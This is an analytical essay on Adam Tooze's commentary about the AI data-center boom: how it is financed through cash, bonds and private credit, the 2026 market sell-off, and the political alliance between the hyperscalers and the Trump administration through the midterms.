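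The case that the economy has idle resources was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew at a 4.3 percent rate and computer prices rose at a 13.1 percent rate, which looks more like a shortage than idle resources. Tooze appears to accept at least part of this. His *Top Links 1273 AI price shock. A miserable decade in the UK* (2026), from November 2, opens with a line about "serious inflationary pressures" from the AI build-out.

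### Cash first, then debt

Government stimulus usually increases the public deficit. Tooze told Abadi that the AI boom is instead funded by "various types of private credit" and the companies' own cash. By then, he had been following the shift from cash to credit in his digests for more than a year.

A Financial Times passage that Tooze excerpted in his 2025 digest "Hyper-scaling" reports that the hyperscalers' own cash flow largely covered their costs in 2024, but that some economists doubted cash reserves could cover much more. It also reports that revenue from generative AI was only $45 billion that year, though Morgan Stanley analysts expected more than $1 trillion by 2028. Their forecast of $1.4 trillion in capex by the big companies up to 2029 already looks much too low, since the four companies' plans for 2026 alone come to more than half of it.

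The simplest way for a large company to borrow is to sell bonds, which it promises to repay later with interest. One of Tooze's digests projects that hyperscalers will be half of the ten largest investment-grade borrowers by 2030. In it, he also quotes the Financial Times, which explains that banks and telecom companies used to dominate the list, and that this largely protected bond investors from a crash in technology shares. Pension funds that bought bonds as a safe balance to their shares may now find that both are exposed to such a crash.

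Private credit means loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. The loans rarely trade, so outsiders have trouble learning their terms or value. Aldasoro and colleagues expect the size of the boom to push companies from cash toward debt, with private credit playing a rapidly growing role.

A company with little else to pledge can borrow against the Nvidia chips it is buying, and the lender can take the chips if the company defaults. Such loans were the lead item in one of Tooze's digests as early as November 2024. Chips lose value as better ones arrive, and they would lose it fastest in a slump in demand for AI, when borrowers are most likely to default. The main risk is at "neoclouds", smaller companies that buy AI chips and rent them out, which Tooze named in the title of *Top Links 1219 Don't fight the bond market. Neoclouds, neo-risks* (2026).

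Bivens argues that the US housing crash was so destructive because huge debts were backed by homes whose value collapsed. In the dot-com boom, investors mostly bought shares, and when companies failed, most of the losses did not spread beyond shareholders. Bivens thought AI looked more like the dot-com boom. In his data, which ran to the end of 2025, companies could still pay for most of their investment out of profits.

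That has become less true during 2026. The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's October report "Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out". Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. A company with negative free cash flow can still report a profit, but it has to borrow, sell shares or run down its savings.

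Borrowing has also become more expensive. *The AI boom is running out of credit* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that yields on top-rated data-center bonds rose from less than 5 percent at the start of the year to nearly 7 percent by mid-November. Analysts at investment banks warn that selling new bonds becomes much harder as yields approach 8 percent. Some of the increase is unrelated to AI, because yields on US government bonds also rose, passing 5 percent in September. Two extra percentage points of interest on $100 billion of debt cost $2 billion a year, which Microsoft could easily absorb but which might put a neocloud out of business.

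It is less clear whether the boom is raising interest rates for everyone else, as Furman's argument requires. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Sebastian Mallaby asks how a few hundred billion dollars of AI debt could disturb a Treasury market of almost $32 trillion. That comparison somewhat understates the pressure, because it sets new AI borrowing against all outstanding Treasury debt rather than the much smaller amount of new Treasury borrowing each year.

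Tooze had become much harsher about the financing by October. In a Financial Times column that he quotes in *Against historic normalization* (2026), he writes that "junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" help fuel today's dangerous technologies. He also repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might, which makes the boom harder for a government to stop.

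### Record shares beside gold and an oil shock

In the February conversation Tooze called the boom a jolt "in a positive sense". His essays on the markets are gloomier. Chartbook 422 starts with the puzzle that shares and gold both soared in 2025, although investors usually buy shares when they are hopeful and gold when they are afraid. Researchers at the BIS found that this was the first time in at least 50 years that both had shown explosive price growth at once. They interpret this cautiously, and the BIS's *Bubble conditions in US equities and gold?* (2025) calls the identification of bubbles an open question among academics.

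The investor Ruchir Sharma's explanation is excess money left over from pandemic stimulus and loose monetary policy. Tooze calls this a "cocktail" of separate arguments that don't all fit together. He prefers the explanation that rising prices make investors and lenders more confident, which leads to new credit and raises prices further. Small investors, encouraged by the media, led the buying while institutions were taking money out of US shares. Tooze takes some comfort from that, provided the small investors haven't borrowed heavily.

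Tooze thinks the financial analysts have missed who owns the assets. The gains of 2025 went mainly to the top 20 percent of American earners. This connects with Bivens's estimate, since these are mostly the households that spend more when the market rises. A boom that supports consumption in this way can leave most people feeling no better off.

By May 2026, when Tooze wrote Chartbook 447, war with Iran had driven oil to around $100 a barrel and the S&P 500 was setting records. A UBS analysis that he quotes found that 42 stocks were producing most of the index's returns, compared with about 100 normally. He was also suspicious of the tech companies' profits, because gains on private investments, mainly in AI companies, made up over half of Alphabet's net income in the first quarter and nearly half of Amazon's. Since OpenAI and Anthropic also accounted for about half of the cloud orders at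 Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, Tooze concludes that "the money is going around and around."

The essay's main warning comes from the economist Gita Gopinath, who thinks investors stay calm because they expect governments to rescue them, as they did in the pandemic. High public debt makes another large rescue harder, and if investors stop believing a rescue will come, shares and government bonds could fall together.

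### The fall in AI shares since October 2026

On October 26, in *Top Links 1266 Winter arrives in the market. No one owns protectionism* (2026), Tooze shared Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong's description of a rout in technology shares that felt like "the sudden arrival of winter after a long summer". The worst of the rout came after Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months". Taiwan's main index had its largest fall ever in points. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) links that fall to uncertainty about American data-center policy after the election.

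Politics was therefore part of the cause, along with worries about debt and returns. Tooze had warned about debt and inflated profits, but Chartbook 447 doesn't mention voters turning against data centers. Yardeni (2026), in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*, calls the backlash a "speed bump", noting that overseas earnings were still rising as share valuations fell. Perkins, whom Tooze quotes in *Top Links 1267 Cracks in the AI boom. China's grumpy universities* (2026), doesn't dispute that AI revenue is growing fast.

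The combination Gopinath feared did not appear, at least at first. Armstrong describes an "epic Treasury rally" alongside the fall in technology shares, so investors were still treating government debt as safe. This also supports Furman somewhat, because a bond rally means lower interest rates, as he would expect if investors thought the boom was fading. A few days of trading isn't enough to settle the question, and bonds may have rallied for other reasons.

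Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest initial public offering in history and ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion, despite a net loss of $104 billion in nine months, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). The article that Tooze quoted in May put its value at $380 billion. Alphabet and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, so the rise should add to their reported profits. Now that the shares trade publicly, a fall in their price would reduce those profits just as directly.

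Shares recovered somewhat in late November, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on November 23. Huang had resigned less than two weeks earlier, according to NPR's "Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia". Tooze's headline, *Top Links 1298 The Huang bounce and dead cats. Institutional hospicing* (2026), alludes to the "dead cat bounce", traders' name for a brief recovery in a falling market. By December 4 the Nasdaq was slightly below its November 5 close.

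The effect on the wider economy has probably been small so far. If all household shareholdings had fallen by 12 percent, Bivens's figure of 2 cents less spending per dollar of lost wealth would imply a drop in consumer spending of about $100 billion, or 0.3 percent of GDP. The actual drop was probably smaller, because most shares have little to do with AI. The four largest companies still planned to spend more than $740 billion in 2026. Much of that money was already committed when share prices fell, so their 2027 budgets will be a better test of whether the private stimulus is ending.

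## Why Tooze thinks the boom helps the Trump administration

A falling stock market would hurt any president, so the Trump administration has good reason to want the boom to last. In Chartbook 410, published in September 2025, Tooze asks what technology companies gain from their relationship with the administration. Their executives had been gathering around Donald Trump in Washington and on trips to Britain and the Gulf, which puzzled people who thought of Silicon Valley as liberal. Tooze thinks that reputation came from factors such as West Coast politics and the attitudes of tech workers and customers, rather than from anything inherent in the industry. He thinks the pressure of the data-center build-out explains the change better than ideology or personal greed does.

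### An alliance of convenience

According to Tooze, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta believe that the next few months or quarters will settle who leads in AI. They have plenty of money and could easily raise more, so they mainly want politicians, regulators and courts to stay out of their way. For them, a legal dispute that delays a project by two years is almost as bad as a ban.

Tooze guesses that the companies grasped the scale of the task around 2023. They had some complaints about Joe Biden, but their bigger problem was that nobody could predict the 2024 election, so they hedged by making friends on the right. He cites no document or interview to support this. Trump turned out to suit them well. Tooze describes him as "up for grabs", a president with few deep convictions who likes big numbers and responds to flattery. His administration also has no commitment to antitrust law and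 is keen on tax cuts.

Trump's MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement is in a hurry too. Its leaders want to remake American political and cultural institutions, with Vice President JD Vance as Trump's successor, and to convince opponents that the new order is permanent. Both groups therefore expect the years up to 2028 to decide the long-term future. Neither has much reason to care about the medium term, when the damage from weaker government agencies, erratic tariffs and tighter visa rules would show. Tooze points out that this reverses a familiar complaint about democracy, that politicians look no further than the next election while business has to be patient.

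Tooze calls the overlap between the AI boom and the Trump administration a "malign coincidence" because he thinks the two are allied for convenience, and neither caused the other or deeply needs it. His argument implies that the companies would have built about as fast if Kamala Harris had won in 2024, though they might have faced more lawsuits.

Tooze distinguishes the hyperscalers from Trump's louder supporters in technology. Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen supply ideological enthusiasm. In the essay, Tooze calls Palantir one of the "running dogs" and the hyperscalers the "big beasts". Their interests can also conflict. In July 2024, Tooze argued in Chartbook 300 that the Silicon Valley investors behind Vance wanted antitrust action against the big platforms. He discusses Elon Musk in separate essays, where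 he takes Musk's rocket business seriously as a vision of the future.

### A claim about mood

Tooze thinks the AI boom helps Trump by improving the mood about the economy. Investors were very optimistic about the American economy in the winter of 2024–25. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal jobs and programs, and the "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025 then damaged that optimism. The AI build-out restored it, which pleased the White House and made business leaders complacent while the administration continued to dismantle institutions.

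For companies outside technology, Tooze cites Gillian Tett of the Financial Times, who observes that many executives like Trump's deregulation of AI. She adds that the boom lets them discuss uncertainty with investors without naming Trump, and calls AI "the ultimate distraction device for the C-suite", meaning top management. Tooze concludes that the boom insulates the administration from elite criticism.

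The boom's benefit to the administration doesn't depend on how much it adds to GDP. Server imports greatly reduce its contribution to growth, but they don't reduce the optimism it creates. A large order for chips made in Taiwan can raise Nvidia's share price and give a chief executive good news to talk about, whether or not it adds to American output. The boom affects both optimism and growth through the stock market, which Bivens thinks has supported the economy more than AI capex has.

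The claim about mood is harder to check than the claim about GDP. A researcher could count how often executives mention Trump, tariffs and AI in calls with investors, before and after April 2025. Tooze offers no count, and the passage from Tett is a columnist's impression. Even a clear drop in mentions of Trump wouldn't show that AI caused it, since executives may have kept quiet for other reasons.

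### Electric power and four possible outcomes

Tooze thinks the most important practical tension in the alliance may be over electricity. Trump's hostility to renewable energy makes no sense for companies that need huge amounts of power. Still, Tooze expects it only to raise their costs at the margin, and advises readers not to bet on "the lack of windmills" stopping them. He adds that Trump has opened the door to AI projects in the Gulf, which has plenty of energy.

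The obvious substitute for wind and solar in the United States is gas, and gas turbines were already scarce. Tooze knew this, because a digest he published in June 2025 included an article on the shortage, according to which manufacturers had orders stretching to 2029 and beyond. He may have been too relaxed about the power supply, but his forecast has held so far, and the companies raised their spending plans throughout 2026. He left out that utilities can pass higher costs on to voters through their household bills.

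He did say that the alliance could fail. The midterms might go badly for Trump, Vance's succession might "blow up", or the AI boom might prove to be hype. At the end of the essay Tooze draws a two-by-two grid of future scenarios and leaves its four boxes unlabeled. The questions he asks about it suggest what the two dimensions are:

| | AI delivers | The AI boom deflates |
|---|---|---|
| **MAGA prevails** | Would the alliance last? | No question asked |
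| **MAGA fails** | No question asked | What would a Democratic comeback look like amid the wreckage? |

Tooze thought these options might begin to take shape "as soon as 2026", and he was right about the politics. A year later, the United States seems closest to the bottom left box, which he asked nothing about. Republicans have lost Congress, while the companies are still building data centers and AI revenue is still growing, despite the fall in share prices.

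### How Tooze extended the argument

In December 2025 Tooze returned to the gap between the technology companies and everyone else in Chartbook 420, *Is "decline" really Europe's problem*, which is about European productivity. International Labour Organization data put output per hour in Western Europe slightly above the American level, while the figures most economists use show the United States ahead. Accepting the second set for the sake of argument, Tooze finds that America's leading technology firms are outperforming Europe but the American economy as a whole is not. He pictures the rich countries as a letter K, with the superstar companies on the rising arm ("call it California") and Europe and the rest of the United States on the falling arm.

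The essay suggests a limit to how much the boom can protect the Trump administration, although Trump isn't its subject. Gains in the rising part of the economy reach executives and shareholders first, and most voters are in the other part. Tooze also remarks that the story about the American economy, including AI, had soured during 2025. This fits poorly with Chartbook 410, published only three months earlier, in which he described the boom as bringing back the good times.

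In *Global imbalances* (Chartbook 442, April 2026), Tooze lists the AI boom as one of four radical forces of the mid-2020s, along with Trump's trade policy, the US budget deficit and China's turn to industrial policy. American data centers buy so many chips that their orders visibly shift trade patterns, above all the exports of Taiwan and South Korea. He also notes that foreign investors keep buying shares in America's largest companies, whatever they think of its government, because they don't want to miss the returns. This resembles his argument about executives in Chartbook 410, although he doesn't draw the parallel. In both cases, people who might have reacted against Trump's policies have a financial reason not to.

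By June, when Tooze called AI the driving force of US capital accumulation in Chartbook 451, he was more worried about workers. He cites the economist William Nordhaus on the "euthanasia of the labouring classes". If AI is the main driver of accumulation, the hyperscalers are more than an ordinary lobby, and a Democratic president would also have to come to terms with them.

Tooze (2026) follows up most fully in Chartbook 456, *Alien v. Predator or MAGA meets AI*, an essay for the country's 250th anniversary in July. He borrows the idea of a "crossover" film, in which monsters from separate stories meet. He argues that the United States, unlike China, no longer has a single program and is better seen as a zone from which unrelated forces emerge. Engineers built the atomic bomb and the early rockets under state control, but private companies and investors control AI, and neither Biden nor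 Trump settled what the state's role should be. Apart from occasional Pentagon interventions over national security, Tooze finds that Washington is excited about the new wealth and silent about its consequences.

Tooze contrasts that silence with a Bank for International Settlements scenario in which labor's share of income falls to 20 percent over forty years. He calls this extreme, but says investors are betting trillions of dollars on it. More Americans now have a small stake in that bet. The poorest fifth hold 15 percent of their wealth in shares, twice the 1998 proportion, compared with half or more for the richest 1 percent.

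By this point Tooze has largely dropped his distinction between the hyperscalers and Musk. The main actors in Chartbook 456 are "broligarchs" with enormous egos, who deal in rockets, chips and AI models. He thus brings personal ambition back into his explanation, after earlier treating it as secondary to technology and competition.

### Other explanations for the companies' behavior

Low taxes and light regulation could explain the alliance without any theory about urgency. Tooze lists both among the alliance's advantages, so he disagrees with this explanation mainly over emphasis. The tariff exemptions for AI-related imports support the simpler explanation, because a company that doesn't have to pay most of a tariff has little reason to campaign against it, even if its managers plan far ahead.

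Fear of reprisal is a more serious rival explanation for corporate silence. Tooze has written about it in essays on bullying as a form of power and on Trump's orders against law firms. In his account of the Davos meeting in January 2026, a chief executive advises him to expect a beating from the administration and then settle on its terms. The law firm Paul Weiss and Columbia University both made deals with Trump, though neither was racing to build data centers, so fear can evidently produce compliance without a boom. In April 2025, with markets in turmoil after the tariffs, Tooze was already describing self-censorship by liberals in finance, which is hard to attribute to AI optimism. Fear probably explains much of the silence among ordinary companies, and Tett's distraction made that silence more comfortable. Fear explains less about the hyperscalers' eagerness, which went beyond keeping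 quiet.

Ideology would matter most if the companies stayed loyal to MAGA after it stopped being useful, and it is too early to know whether they will. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the present with the late nineteenth-century Gilded Age, when railroad money tainted American democracy. On this view, the danger is how much power the hyperscalers hold, which would remain after Trump left office. Tooze's account gives more weight to timing.

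Even so, the government may now depend on the AI boom more than the phrase "alliance of convenience" suggests. If stopping the boom would crash the stock market, the Trump administration needs it to continue, and so would its successor. In October 2026, Tooze still listed the malign coincidence among his continuing themes, in the essay that contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project.

### The midterms and the White House accord

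In the midterms, the first large test, Democrats led the national vote by about 13 percentage points, the widest margin since 1982, according to *US mid-terms* (Roberts, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Democratic candidates for governor also won in Georgia, Ohio and Texas after pledging a pause or slowdown in the building of data centers. More than 40 percent of the capacity that companies plan to build nationwide is in these states. More than a dozen Ohio towns voted to halt or restrict new projects.

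In *After the midterms* (Chartbook 483), published the next morning, Tooze (2026) writes that AI data centers "were on this ballot" and suffered "a devastating reversal", with 60 gigawatts of capacity and $200 billion of investment at stake in Texas alone. But his explanation of the result begins with the cost of living, and also includes corruption, immigration raids and the war with Iran.

Other observers give AI a smaller part in the result. According to *The AI Boom Meets Its Political Limit* (2026), from the anonymous newsletter Moveable Feed, data centers were not the central issue in most places. Candidates tied them to things voters already cared about, such as utility bills, water and tax breaks. Transformer's November analysis, "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy", likewise found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is compatible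 with Tooze's reading, since a governor who promised to slow construction can do so even if people voted over petrol prices. But the new governor of Texas will face a Republican legislature, so the reversal may be less devastating than it looked on election night.

Chartbook 410 is about elite criticism, not voters, and Tooze had named the midterms as a risk, so the November election result doesn't refute it. But the result fits less well with his picture of two partners each facing its own uncertainty, because their problems became connected. Data centers gave Democrats something to campaign against, which made the AI industry a less convenient ally for the administration, and the Democratic victory then frightened AI investors.

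Investors distinguished between the big companies and the small ones, much as Tooze had. Baker (2026), in *The beginning of the end of the AI bubble?*, reports that shares in CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, fell 15.4 percent in election week, while Alphabet's rose 2.1 percent. If the boom was keeping executives quiet, the wider sell-off should make them more willing to criticize Trump. In his essay, Tooze looks to Congress to "develop a spine" and does not mention a revolt by business leaders.

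The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits Tooze's account better. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with Trump on September 29, 2026. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in "What's In A Name?". One would expect a voluntary deal with a grand title from the president Tooze describes, and it leaves the companies free to build. In November, Bloomberg quoted Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

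The accord is harder to reconcile with the silence that Tooze found in Washington in July. Six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' December report "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor". Google and Meta are among the six, but Amazon and Microsoft are not. Tooze's Manhattan Project essay, published four days after the signing, doesn't mention the accord. If the standards stay voluntary, they will delay the hyperscalers very little, and Tooze says time is what they care about most.

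Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Big Tech's Political Headache and the Fight for America's Future* asks whether they will challenge the industry or just offer it a more acceptable way forward. Tooze also has doubts about the Democrats. He writes that their camp is itself "deeply implicated" in Trump's mix of policies, which he calls a "speedball economy" after the drug cocktail of a stimulant and an opiate. If the companies attached themselves to Trump only as a hedge, they should now start courting Democrats as they courted the right before 2024.
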